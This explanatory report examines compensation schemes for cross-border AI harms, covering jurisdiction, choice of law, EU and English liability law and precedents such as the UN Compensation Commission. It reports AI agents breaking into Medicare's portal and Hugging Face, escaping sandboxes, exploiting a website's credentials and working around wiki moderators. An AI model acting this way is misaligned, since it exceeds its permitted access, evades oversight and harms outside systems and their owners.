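# Designing compensation schemes for cross-border harms caused by AI systems

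## What counts as cross-border AI harm, and why do lawsuits often fail to pay for it?

A cross-border AI harm is an injury or loss that a person or organisation suffers in one country from an AI system developed, run or directed from another. Victims normally seek money through a lawsuit, which works only if they can name a defendant, bring that defendant before a court, prove the case and collect the award. After wars, oil spills, nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, many victims could not complete all these steps, and governments set up commissions or funds to pay them. A compensation scheme for AI would borrow from those bodies and would need rules on who may claim, what counts as proof, how large the payments are and who supplies the money.

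An AI model's developer is the company that trains it, and its deployer is whoever uses it in a product, service or task. The two are often different firms in different countries. In the best-documented incidents of 2026, the American company OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was both.

One of those incidents happened in Australia early on 19 June 2026 (18 June in California), when an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had given it a research task on medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)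 reconstructs the sequence from emails that a minister tabled in parliament. By OpenAI's account, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server. The company found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion around 11 August, while reviewing old agent runs. It notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. It sent the notice to a public inbox for cybersecurity tips, where staff saw it the following afternoon. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long", though his deputy called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026).

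Some Australian academics wanted OpenAI prosecuted. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explained that an AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot legally have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company or somebody in it had intent or knowledge, for an act that nobody there directed or foresaw, which Hattie thought "very difficult". A civil negligence claim does not require intent, but it does require a loss, and the visible loss here is little more than the cost of investigating and cleaning up.

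Three weeks after the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the two companies first spoke about it around 20 July, according to a Reuters report that Teknisk Ukeblad relayed in Norway. OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to notice that its own agent was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had gone to the FBI. Hugging Face is based in New York, so this was largely a domestic American case, but it is the best-documented example of what a victim can and cannot find out.

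Whether anyone has to pay depends first on the type of liability. Under fault liability, a defendant pays only if it acted carelessly (negligence) or did wrong on purpose. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, gives the example of blasting with dynamite, where debris may land somewhere unexpected even if the crew takes every precaution. Even under strict liability, a claimant has to show who caused the harm, and can collect only if that party has money.

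A no-fault fund is a pool of money that pays people with a covered injury regardless of who was to blame, so the victim's claim does not need a defendant. A mass-claims body is a commission or tribunal that decides many similar claims from one event or series of events, and it may or may not consider fault. A fund that has paid a victim can sometimes recover the money from whoever caused the harm, a right called recourse. The victim then gets paid early, while the fund, which has lawyers and can wait, pursues repayment.

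### Four situations

In the Medicare intrusion, the actor is known but abroad. OpenAI admitted what its agent had done and offered to supply evidence. Distance is the obstacle to a lawsuit because the defendant, its staff and its records are mostly in the United States.

Other harms have many contributors and no clear culprit. In one case OpenAI has described, Irregular, a security firm that evaluates AI models, was testing an OpenAI model when a misconfiguration gave the model access to the internet. The model appears to have exploited a basic security flaw in somebody's website, and it then found and used credentials to operate the site. OpenAI built the model, Irregular ran the test and the site had weak security, so OpenAI, Irregular and the site's owner can each blame the other two. If a court decides that all three took reasonable care, none of them owes compensation under fault liability.

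Sometimes nobody can trace who was behind the harm. In 2026 AI agents put roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. Moderators began deleting the pages in June, and Fortune (2026) reports that one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others to find. The public learned whose agents they were only in September, after researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history and OpenAI acknowledged the episode (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). This outcome was fairly lucky, because the wiki kept good records and the agents belonged to a large company with a reputation to protect. The victim of a fraudster who runs a freely downloadable model on rented servers may have neither advantage.

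Finally, the loss can exceed the responsible party's assets. Suppose a ten-person software firm deploys an agent that corrupts the accounts of 10,000 small businesses abroad, costing each one $5,000, or $50 million in total. If the firm has $2 million in assets and insurance, each business would receive $200, before lawyers' fees, even if all of them won their claims in full.

One event can move between these situations. Hugging Face could not identify its attacker at first, but the attacker was known about nine days later.

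### One patient's lawsuit

In a hypothetical case, an American developer runs an AI agent on servers in Texas. To finish an unrelated task, the agent breaks into the computer system of a clinic in Hamburg and overwrites the allergy entry in a patient's file. The clinic gives her a drug she cannot tolerate, and she spends a month in hospital. Because the developer is known and solvent, she is in about as good a position to seek compensation as a foreign victim can be.

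A victim in Hamburg who wants to sue an American AI developer needs a court with jurisdiction, meaning legal power over the defendant. The EU's common rules, in the Brussels I Regulation, deal mainly with defendants based in the Union, so she relies on German procedural law, which allows a victim to sue where the wrong took place, including the place of injury. A Hamburg court will probably hear her case. She could instead sue in the developer's home state, where lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, but an American judge may dismiss a foreigner's case if a court abroad is a more convenient place to try it.

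The Hamburg court must then choose which country's law to apply. The EU's Rome II Regulation, which has applied since 2009, sets the general rule for harm outside contracts. The court applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the act that caused it took place or where its indirect consequences are felt. For her, that means German law. Exceptions apply, for instance, when both parties live in the same country or the case is manifestly more closely connected to another country. Product liability claims have their own sequence of rules, starting with the law of the victim's home country if the product was on sale there.

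The place-of-damage rule helps a single victim because courts apply the law she lives under, but it works badly for a mass event. If the same agent had damaged records in twelve countries, European judges could have to apply twelve different laws on fault, causation and damages to the same conduct by one company.

She will have trouble getting evidence. To win an ordinary negligence claim, she has to prove that the developer was careless, and the proof is in the developer's logs, test plans and internal messages. German courts are much less willing than American ones to make an opponent hand over documents. An American statute helps by letting a federal court order a company in its district to supply evidence for a foreign case, but she has to know what to ask for, and the judge can refuse.

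In the Hugging Face breach, for example, much of what the public knows about fault came from OpenAI itself. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes the company's technical report of August 2026, which showed that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had seen models escaping their sandbox, the closed environment for tests, in late May and had let the evaluation run. That evidence would help a claimant argue that OpenAI was at fault.

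But OpenAI also set the terms of the outside review. Fortune reports that the reviewers, two from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Three weeks after OpenAI's report, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported that other researchers had traced OpenAI agents hijacking Hugging Face accounts and probing the site as early as May. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), American state attorneys general sought all materials on the breach and on any earlier intrusion by an OpenAI model. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, later wrote to the company that its answers were insufficient and that it had failed to release the logs. A patient in Hamburg would have much less leverage than a congressman to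 obtain such records.

She must also prove causation, which usually means showing that she would not have been injured but for the defendant's conduct. The developer will argue that the clinic may have run outdated software and that the nurse may never have asked about allergies.

Suppose she wins anyway and the court awards her €80,000. If the developer has no assets in Germany, she has to ask a court in the United States to enforce the judgment under state law. Most states recognise foreign money judgments in principle, but the defendant can object that the German court lacked jurisdiction by American standards, and a company with no office or customers in Germany has a reasonable argument. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, a treaty on enforcing judgments abroad, might not help much even between two countries that have joined it. For physical injury, it mainly covers judgments from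 the country where the defendant's harmful act took place, regardless of where the victim was harmed. Her lawyers would have to argue that the agent acted in Hamburg, on the clinic's server, and that the developer's conduct in Texas is irrelevant. Fees for lawyers in both countries could easily reach €80,000 before a court decides that question.

### The law in December 2026

When the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, it argued that national rules based on fault "are not suited to handling liability claims" over AI (quoted in Wiggin, *EU AI Liability Directive*). The proposal kept fault liability but made fault easier to prove, mainly through lighter evidence requirements for claimants, court powers to request evidence from AI providers, and a presumption of causation under certain conditions (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew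 proposal for a Directive*). The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it expected no agreement among governments, and it published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). Fault-based claims over AI therefore fall back on each country's own law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for the directive to be revived, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, found that the centre-right opposed this.

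Europe did keep a strict liability law. The revised Product Liability Directive, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the EU market or go into service there after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, and a correction in May 2026 moved the date by a day.)

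The directive fixes much of what went wrong in the Hamburg case for people physically injured by a marketed AI product. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, its authorised representative and the importer are also liable, so the victim can sue a defendant in the Union. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Defendants may rebut any of these presumptions, but they cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to the victim.

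The directive leaves wide gaps, though. Only natural persons can claim, so a government agency like Services Australia or a company like Hugging Face gets nothing from it. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of private data. It does not cover money that an AI agent loses on a customer's behalf. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves such losses with the client. A developer that sells directly over the internet may also have no importer.

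The directive may not help the Hamburg patient either. She was injured by an agent that the developer was using internally, and a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service there. Her lawyers could reply that the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes firms that develop a product for their own use, and that an agent running on a server in Hamburg is in use in the Union. No court has ruled on this argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, describes the same gap, saying that neither individuals nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm.

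National governments also have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December, and many are late. With under four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. On 1 December, Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) told readers to expect Germany's new rules on the 9th. On 4 December, Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) found that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament. The delay hurts victims because, under EU law, a person cannot rely directly on a directive against a private company. An Austrian victim would have to ask the court to interpret the old statute more broadly, or sue the Austrian state for its lateness.

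The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, is more optimistic about existing law, at least in England. In a legal statement published on 7 July 2026, it concluded that English law generally needs no special regime to handle AI harms that nobody caused deliberately, as Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains. The statement does not bind courts, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out that English judges adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

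The taskforce has a good case on several points. It considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system that acts autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A company that had watched its models leave their sandbox in May would have trouble calling a break-in in July unforeseeable. English courts can also deal with several wrongdoers at once. When several parties have each breached a duty of care and no single breach was necessary or sufficient for the harm, it may be enough that a defendant "materially contributed to the damage", according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). And some duties stay with an organisation whatever tools it uses. A hospital, for example, has a duty to treat patients safely, so it may have to pay for an AI failure even if it was careful in adopting the AI, which again gives the victim somebody local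 to sue.

Victims struggle to get compensation when nobody was careless or the careless party cannot be found. English strict liability typically covers AI only inside a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). For other AI, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) accepts that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so the victim bears the loss. Compensation is even harder to get for criminal misuse. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the firm could and should have prevented it. The more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the circumstances must be for the firm to be liable. So if an untraceable fraudster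 uses a general-purpose model to empty someone's savings account, the victim cannot sue the fraudster, and the developer probably owes nothing.

As the taskforce reads it, English law works well against a known actor abroad until the victim has to collect in another country. It can deal with many contributors if each breached a duty, but not if they were all reasonably careful. It offers no solution when the actor can't be traced or the loss exceeds the defendant's assets. These last two problems fall outside the taskforce's subject, which was who owes money under English private law.

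Article 8(5) of the EU directive allows, but does not require, member states to use existing compensation schemes or create new ones for victims of defective products when no one can be held liable or the liable parties are insolvent. These schemes should preferably not use public money, and a victim would still need to show that a defective product caused the harm.

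## How did international commissions decide millions of claims with little evidence?

The largest attempt to compensate people with little evidence followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. The United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC) received about 2.69 million claims for a total of $352.5 billion. It awarded $52.4 billion on about 1.5 million of them, according to the UNCC's *The Claims*. Most of the claimants were foreign workers and their families who had left Kuwait or Iraq in a hurry, often without payslips, receipts or bank papers. Many of their employers had shut down or could not answer letters.

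A Sri Lankan cleaner who fled Kuwait City that autumn would have had even less chance in an ordinary court than the patient in Hamburg. States are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts, so she could not have sued Iraq in Sri Lanka, and suing in Baghdad was hardly realistic. Yet the UNCC paid hundreds of thousands of people in her position.

### Liability settled in advance

In Resolution 687 of April 1991, the UN Security Council affirmed that Iraq was liable for any direct loss, damage or injury that its invasion and occupation of Kuwait had caused to foreign governments, nationals and corporations. Iraq accepted the resolution as a condition of the ceasefire. Claimants therefore did not have to prove that Iraq had acted wrongfully. They also did not need to find a court with jurisdiction or a way to enforce a judgment, because a UN fund paid the compensation.

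Three questions remained, according to the commission's final report, *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (Gaffey, 2022): whether the loss was a direct result of the invasion, whether the claimant had really suffered it, and how much it was worth. Nineteen panels of outside experts in law, accounting, insurance, engineering and other fields answered these questions. A secretariat that grew to more than 300 people prepared the files. A Governing Council with the same member states as the Security Council approved each award, and nobody could appeal.

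The word "direct" could have been disputed in every case, so the Governing Council defined it with a list of situations. A loss counted if it resulted from military operations by either side between 2 August 1990 and 2 March 1991, from leaving Iraq or Kuwait or being unable to leave, from the acts of Iraqi officials, from the breakdown of civil order, or from hostage-taking. A shopkeeper in Kuwait City whose stock was looted did not need to know whether soldiers or neighbours had taken it, since the list covered both. Losses caused only by the trade embargo against Iraq did not count, and neither did Iraq's ordinary debts from before the invasion.

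The list worked less well for environmental damage. Retreating Iraqi forces set fire to about 700 oil wells, and twelve governments filed 168 environmental claims. In many places nobody had measured the condition of the soil or water before the war, so the commissioners had trouble separating war damage from older pollution. They awarded $5.3 billion of the roughly $85 billion claimed.

### Six categories and their standards of proof

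The Governing Council sorted claims into six categories by type of claimant and amount claimed. In category A, for people who had to leave Kuwait or Iraq, it fixed the award at $2,500 for an individual and $5,000 for a family. These amounts rose to $4,000 and $8,000 for those who promised not to claim in any other category. Category B paid $2,500 for a serious injury or the death of a spouse, child or parent, up to $10,000 for a family. People with larger losses could treat this sum as an advance and claim the rest elsewhere.

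The figures below come from the UN Compensation Commission's own table of results, with its subcategories for companies and governments added together.

| Category | Claimants and losses | Claims filed | Claims that won an award | Amount awarded | Share of amount sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Individuals and families who had to leave | 923,158 | 852,499 | $3.15 billion | 91% |
| B | Serious injury or death in the family | 5,734 | 3,935 | $13.4 million | 67% |
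| C | Individual losses up to $100,000 | 1,738,237 | 672,452 | $5.19 billion | 45% |
| D | Individual losses above $100,000 | 11,915 | 10,343 | $3.35 billion | 20% |
| E | Companies and public enterprises | 6,694 | 4,105 | $26.6 billion | 31% |
| F | Governments and international organisations | 393 | 285 | $14.1 billion | 6% |

Individuals made up 99.7% of the successful claimants, but companies, governments and international organisations received almost 78% of the money. For some countries, though, nearly all the money came from the small fixed awards. Sri Lankan claimants received $338 million, of which $321 million was for departure.

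The evidence a claimant needed depended on the category. Under the commission's 1992 Provisional Rules for Claims Procedure, people in category A needed only simple proof that they had left and when, such as a passport stamp or a ticket, and did not have to document any loss. In category B, simple proof of the injury, or of the death and the family relationship, was enough. Category C claimants needed evidence of both the circumstances and the amount of their loss, but only the reasonable minimum for their situation, and less for claims below $20,000. Larger claims needed documents sufficient to show what had happened and what it had cost.

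A lower standard of proof lets in more false claims. But at $2,500 each, a few thousand false claims cost less than one serious mistake over an oil company's claim. Demanding full proof would have shut out most of the honest claimants, because the war had separated them from their papers. The fixed award also made the lower standard workable, since claimants had no reason to exaggerate their losses. A category A claimant could still lie about having been in Kuwait, but would gain nothing by overstating what they had lost there.

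Claimants had to file through a government, which collected the forms, declared that the people named were its nationals or residents, and sent the claims to Geneva in bulk. Palestinians and others without a government to file for them could file through UN agencies. In 2004 the commission ran a special programme for the Bedoun, stateless residents of Kuwait, and 31,868 of them received $2,500 each.

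### Grouping, matching, sampling and modelling

Staff first registered each claim and entered its contents in a database. They then grouped claims by type of loss and by similarity of facts, legal issues and valuation method, and passed them to a panel in instalments. In the first instalment of a group, the panel settled the questions common to the group. It applied those answers to later instalments, which left only checking and arithmetic. Even for large corporate claims, which the rules required panels to review individually, the panels did not have to decide again whether, for example, a contractor could recover the cost of evacuating its staff.

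Departure claims were well suited to computer matching. Governments sent them as computer files and generally kept the paper forms. The secretariat compared names, passport numbers and dates with records from other sources, such as border posts, airlines and evacuation programmes. If an evacuation list showed the cleaner on a flight from Amman in September 1990, the computer could confirm her claim without anyone reading it. A failed match proved much less, because clerks spell Arabic and Sinhala names in several ways in Latin letters, and many people crossed the desert to Jordan without anyone writing down their names.

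Matching depends on a record made by someone other than the claimant, preferably before anyone knew it would affect compensation. For harm by an AI agent, the closest equivalent would be the activity logs of the developer, the deployer and the victim's own systems. In the Medicare case, OpenAI, the company that would have had to pay, had the fullest log.

For claims that the database could not confirm, the rules allowed panels to check a sample when the numbers were large. The arithmetic is easiest to see with invented figures. Suppose a government has sent in 100,000 departure claims that match no record. Reviewers draw 1,000 at random, ask for the paper files and find adequate proof in 850, so they estimate that 85% of the group has adequate proof. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error is

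1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

or about 2.2 percentage points either way. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the group, so the same 1,000 files would do for a million claims.

The panel must still decide what to do with the 99,000 unopened claims. If it pays them all, about $37 million goes to people without adequate proof, although some of them did leave Kuwait. If it rejects them all, some 84,000 people lose a payment they could have justified. It could also pay everyone 85% of the award, a statistical adjustment that would make the total about right but nearly every individual payment wrong. Opening every file saves money only if it costs less than $375 a file, which is 15% of the $2,500 award, and it would delay payment to the honest majority. The UNCC's administrative costs over three decades came to $426 million, or about $159 a claim.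 The figure would have been higher if lawyers had read all 2.69 million files and written to governments about the gaps.

Category C was harder, because people had lost different things worth different amounts. Panels could value some losses from standard tables, such as cars by make, model and year, but they needed a statistical model for household belongings. In outline, a panel reads a sample of claims closely and decides what each is worth. Analysts then look for a formula that reproduces those decisions from facts already in the database, such as the amount claimed, family size and the kind of evidence attached. They apply the formula to the remaining claims, and staff read unusual ones by hand. The UN Compensation Commission's *Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel of Commissioners* (1997), on the fifth instalment of category C, lists both techniques, with sampling for mental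 pain and anguish and for motor vehicles.

A model of this kind treats similar claims alike, which tired reviewers may fail to do. But it can only reproduce the judgments in the sample. A family with an unusual but real loss, such as a collection of musical instruments, will get roughly what the formula predicts for a family of its size and claim, unless someone notices. The commission accepted that risk for claims up to $100,000, but it reviewed the few thousand injury and death claims in category B largely one by one.

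The accuracy of the results is hard to judge. In 2003 the commission found that some people had been paid twice or had received too much, mainly in categories A and C. An investigation traced about $82.9 million in excess awards across 30,000 claims. The commission asked 70 governments and agencies to recover the money, with little success after so many years, and deducted some of it from awards it still owed to governments. It wrote off $30.1 million. Gaffey's report calls this a very low error rate, at about 0.26% of the money awarded to individuals. That percentage covers only duplicates and overpayments that the commission identified and failed to recover. It leaves out unknown numbers of people who were paid once but were never in Kuwait, and of people who were there but got nothing.

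### The Egyptian workers

Before the war, Egyptians working in Iraq deposited wages in Iraqi banks for transfer to their families, but many transfers never arrived. Egypt's central bank filed a consolidated claim on behalf of 915,527 people, covering about 1.24 million transfers worth $491 million. Counted individually, these transfers made up 46% of all claims the UNCC received but only 0.14% of the money sought. The average transfer was $396, far too little to justify hiring a lawyer or even taking up much of an official's time.

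Collecting the claims was unusually easy because the banks could list the transfers, so the workers did not each need to complete a form. But Iraqi banks had owed much of this money before the invasion, and old debts were outside the commission's jurisdiction. The panel therefore had to separate transfers that failed because of the war from transfers that were simply late, and it dealt with jurisdiction first, in a July 1995 decision. It then had to decide what would prove a deposit in a foreign bank. The headnote to the UN Compensation Commission's *Egyptian Workers' Claims* (1997) lists the issues, including the reasonable minimum of evidence and whether the burden of proof should shift to Iraq. The workers were in Egypt and the banks that had taken their money were in Iraq, so a strict burden on claimants would have let Iraq benefit from holding the records.

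In July 1997 the panel finished deciding the merits. It made awards on 223,817 of the 1.24 million transfers, worth $84.4 million in total, or about 18% of the transfers and 17% of the money claimed. The panel seems to have decided each transfer separately, because the average award was $377, close to the average amount claimed. Paying a flat percentage on every transfer, about $68 on average, would have produced the same total with far less effort.

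The payment that included this modest sum for the workers went out on 18 February 1999, eight and a half years after the invasion, according to MEES's *UNCC Pays Out $814Mn To Gulf War Claimants* (1999). Egypt then had six months to pass the money on. The commission paid nothing for more than a million transfers.

The Egyptian claim also distorts the commission's statistics. Without the Egyptian transfers, about 449,000 of some 498,000 category C claims succeeded, or nine in ten, although the awards came to less than half of the amount sought. With the transfers included, only 39% of category C claims received awards. The panels generally believed that ordinary small claimants had suffered a loss but disagreed with them about its size.

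### Where the money came from

Iraq paid for everything, including the commission's own expenses, from its oil revenue. In 1991 the Security Council capped the contribution at 30% of the value of Iraq's oil exports. Very little money came in at first, because Iraq was under sanctions and rejected the UN's early terms for selling oil. Payments increased after December 1996, when exports resumed under the oil-for-food programme. The Security Council cut the share to 25% in 2000 to help meet Iraqis' humanitarian needs, then to 5% in 2003 after the fall of Saddam Hussein.

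In late 2014, Iraq asked to suspend its deposits while it fought the Islamic State group, and the Governing Council agreed, with Kuwait's support. Iraq resumed payments in 2018 at 0.5% of its oil proceeds, and the rate later rose to 1.5% and then 3%. On 13 January 2022, more than thirty years after the commission began work, the fund paid the last $629 million of the last award, to the state-owned Kuwait Petroleum Corporation. Every award had then been paid at its original dollar amount, except for about $50 million that was no longer payable, mostly because governments had not found the claimants by a 2006 deadline. The Governing Council never paid interest, mainly for lack of funds.

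The order of payment mattered while the fund was short of money. The Governing Council first paid each successful claimant in categories A, B and C up to $2,500, before anyone in the other categories received anything. These payments totaled more than $3 billion and went to about 1.5 million people. In the second phase, claimants in any category who were still owed money received up to $25,000, and then up to $75,000 more. Companies and governments did not get payments in the millions until October 2000. A large company with a strong claim might wait a decade longer than a cleaner with a weak one, but the company could borrow in the meantime, which the cleaner probably could not do.

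Even so, payments lagged behind decisions. The commission paid the injury and death awards in full by the end of 1996, but did not finish paying the regular claims in categories A and C until September 2000. Deciding a million claims quickly is of limited use to claimants if the fund has no money to pay them.

### Iraq's part in the proceedings

Iraq objected that it had to pay for claims it had little chance to contest, and some international lawyers agreed. A defendant in an ordinary civil court can see the evidence, question it and appeal. Iraq did not choose any of the commissioners and did not normally see the claim files, though panels could send it the file and invite it to a hearing if a case was unusually large or complex. It received quarterly summaries of the claims and the issues they raised, and could comment on those for categories D, E and F. It had no say on individual claims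 in categories A, B and C, of which 1.5 million succeeded.

Gaffey's report replies that Iraq had accepted liability, that the commission was never meant to be a court, and that Iraqi delegations could address the Governing Council and circulate papers. The fund gave Iraq $14 million for technical help with its defence against the environmental claims. The commission's supporters can also point out that, without much help from Iraq, the panels rejected 85% of the money claimed. Iraq did not always use the chances it had, and it stayed away from a two-day hearing on the Egyptian workers in April 1995, as MEES's *Iraq Fails To Attend UN Compensation Commission Hearing In Geneva* (1995) reported.

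These replies are convincing for the small claims. Iraq knew nothing useful about whether a particular cleaner had boarded a particular plane, and letting it contest 900,000 departure claims would mostly have delayed them. The replies are weaker for categories E and F, which accounted for almost four-fifths of the money. A state can admit causing a war without admitting that an oil company lost a particular sum, and an opponent with its own engineers and accountants can find mistakes in such a claim. The low share of the claimed money that was awarded doesn't settle the matter either, because a claimant who expects a cut may ask for too much. If a fund charges AI developers for harm, their objections will probably be strongest for the same kind of claim, with few claimants and very large sums.

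### Dormant Swiss accounts

The UNCC's claimants lacked documents because of a war, while heirs to Swiss bank accounts often lacked them because the bank had thrown them away. Before and during the Second World War, many Jews and other targets of Nazi persecution put money in Switzerland. When surviving relatives later asked for it, some banks demanded account details that only the dead had known, or death certificates, which the extermination camps did not issue.

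The Claims Resolution Tribunal for Dormant Accounts began work in Zurich in 1997. Its rules required claimants to show only that their entitlement to an account was plausible in light of all the circumstances. This is a much lower standard than the normal test in English and American civil cases, which is whether a claim is more likely true than not. An heir might offer a family tree, an old address that matched the bank's card and an explanation of why the papers were lost. The tribunal could compare rival claims to decide which was better.

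Auditors working for a committee under Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, estimated that Swiss banks had held about 6.9 million accounts between 1933 and 1945. They found no surviving records for about 2.8 million of them. Swiss law had required banks to keep records for only ten years, so much of the destruction of records was legal, but it left claimants without evidence and benefited the banks.

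In 1998 the two largest Swiss banks agreed to pay $1.25 billion to settle lawsuits in the United States, with up to $800 million of it for account owners and their heirs. In its second phase, the tribunal deciding these claims used presumptions to fill gaps in the records. When nothing showed who had emptied an account, it could presume in defined circumstances that the owner had never received the money. When the balance was missing, it used an average 1945 value for that type of account, adjusted to present value. The American court in charge of the settlement eventually approved fixed payments of $5,000 each to about 12,000 people who had a credible story but no account that anyone could find.

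The presumptions about missing records seem well suited to AI, where a company might routinely delete logs after 30 days. They would give an honest company a reason to keep them. But the way the settlement worked also made the standard easier to accept. Once the banks had agreed on a total, a generous decision for one heir cost them nothing extra, though it could leave less for the other people with a share in the fund. Iraq, by contrast, lost more of its oil money with each additional UNCC award.

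### Ukraine: claims before money

Russia has a veto in the Security Council, so Ukraine could not get a resolution like the one that bound Iraq. Ukraine's supporters have instead split the kind of work the UNCC did among three bodies. A register collects claims, a commission is to decide them, and a fund is to pay. Giorgetti, who is vice-chair of the register's board and so not a detached observer, writes in *International Claims Commissions as Reparations* (2025) that this is the first time separate legal instruments have divided the work this way.

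The Register of Damage for Ukraine, in The Hague, began accepting claims in April 2024. Ukrainians use Diia, their government's app, to file claims for harm on Ukrainian territory since 24 February 2022. The register had almost 90,000 claims by early January 2026. *Ukrainians counting the cost of war* (Cunningham, 2026) put the number at 210,000 on 21 November. The headline of LB.ua's *Уже подано 200 тисяч заяв а очікуються мільйони* (2026) refers to 200,000 claims filed and millions expected. At this year's pace of roughly 11,500 new claims a month, the register would need almost six more years to reach even one million.

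Part of the delay came from opening the claim categories gradually. The register opened the last of its 43 categories, which range from the death of a relative to environmental damage, on 30 September 2026. Claimants' beliefs about evidence also contributed. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainians file almost 90,000 applications to Intl Register of Damage RD4U* (2026), the parliamentarian Olena Shuliak said that the worst cases were people who never applied because they thought they needed a perfect set of documents. A lenient standard of proof does not help people who have not heard of it. The UNCC relied on governments to find claimants and explain the forms, and it still had to accept late claims.

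The register checks whether claims are eligible and records those that are, but does not set an amount. At the end of September it held 195,000 claims and had recorded more than 65,000 of them, according to UNN's *Международный Реестр ущерба открыл для подачи все 43 категории заявлений* (2026). Most of the rest were still under review. Early registration helps even if payment is years away, because people can upload photographs, medical papers and property records before they lose them. By contrast, the Egyptian workers' panel was examining deposits five or more years after the event, and the Swiss tribunal had to rely on the evidence that remained after half a century.

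The second body does not exist yet. Thirty-four states and the European Union signed the convention for an International Claims Commission on the day it opened, 16 December 2025. ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026) reported that by 1 October 2026, 40 states and the EU had signed, but only nine states and the EU had ratified. The convention needs 25 ratifications and enough money to start the commission's work. About ten more countries had told Ukraine they planned to ratify soon.

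Nobody has secured money for the awards either. To join the commission, Russia would have to accept responsibility for the damage, honour the awards and reimburse the members' costs (Magliveras, 2025). The present Russian government seems very unlikely to do so. Until it does, or until other governments find a lawful way to use Russian assets, the commission can only decide what Russia owes. Ukraine's representative to the Council of Europe, Mykola Tochytskyi, said that people expect at least a first payment and that trust in the mechanism will not grow until they see one.

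The two commissions that Giorgetti compares with the UNCC give some idea of how much funding matters. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, set up in 1981, could pay successful American claimants from an account of previously frozen Iranian assets that Iran had to keep topped up. It also did not have to decide most of its small claims, because the two governments settled 2,361 of them for a lump sum. The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission had no such account. It awarded about $163 million to Eritrea and its nationals and $174 million to Ethiopia, both small amounts compared with the UNCC's awards, and neither government has paid.

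## How have funds decided causation when no individual case can be proved?

The UNCC rarely had to question whether an invasion could make people flee or lose their property. Vaccine and radiation funds have a harder task because the injuries they cover also happen to people who were never exposed. Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and causes weakness or paralysis, occasionally follows a flu vaccination. It also follows stomach infections and sometimes has no identifiable trigger, and no test on the patient can distinguish these cases.

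Lawyers separate general causation (whether an exposure can cause an injury) from specific causation (whether it caused this person's injury). Studies of large groups can often settle general causation but are much less help with specific causation, because a study that finds 50 extra cases of an illness does not identify which 50 people the exposure made ill. A fund still has to choose a rule for whom to pay, and under any rule it will pay some people whose injury had another cause, refuse some whom the exposure injured, or both.

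### The Vaccine Injury Table

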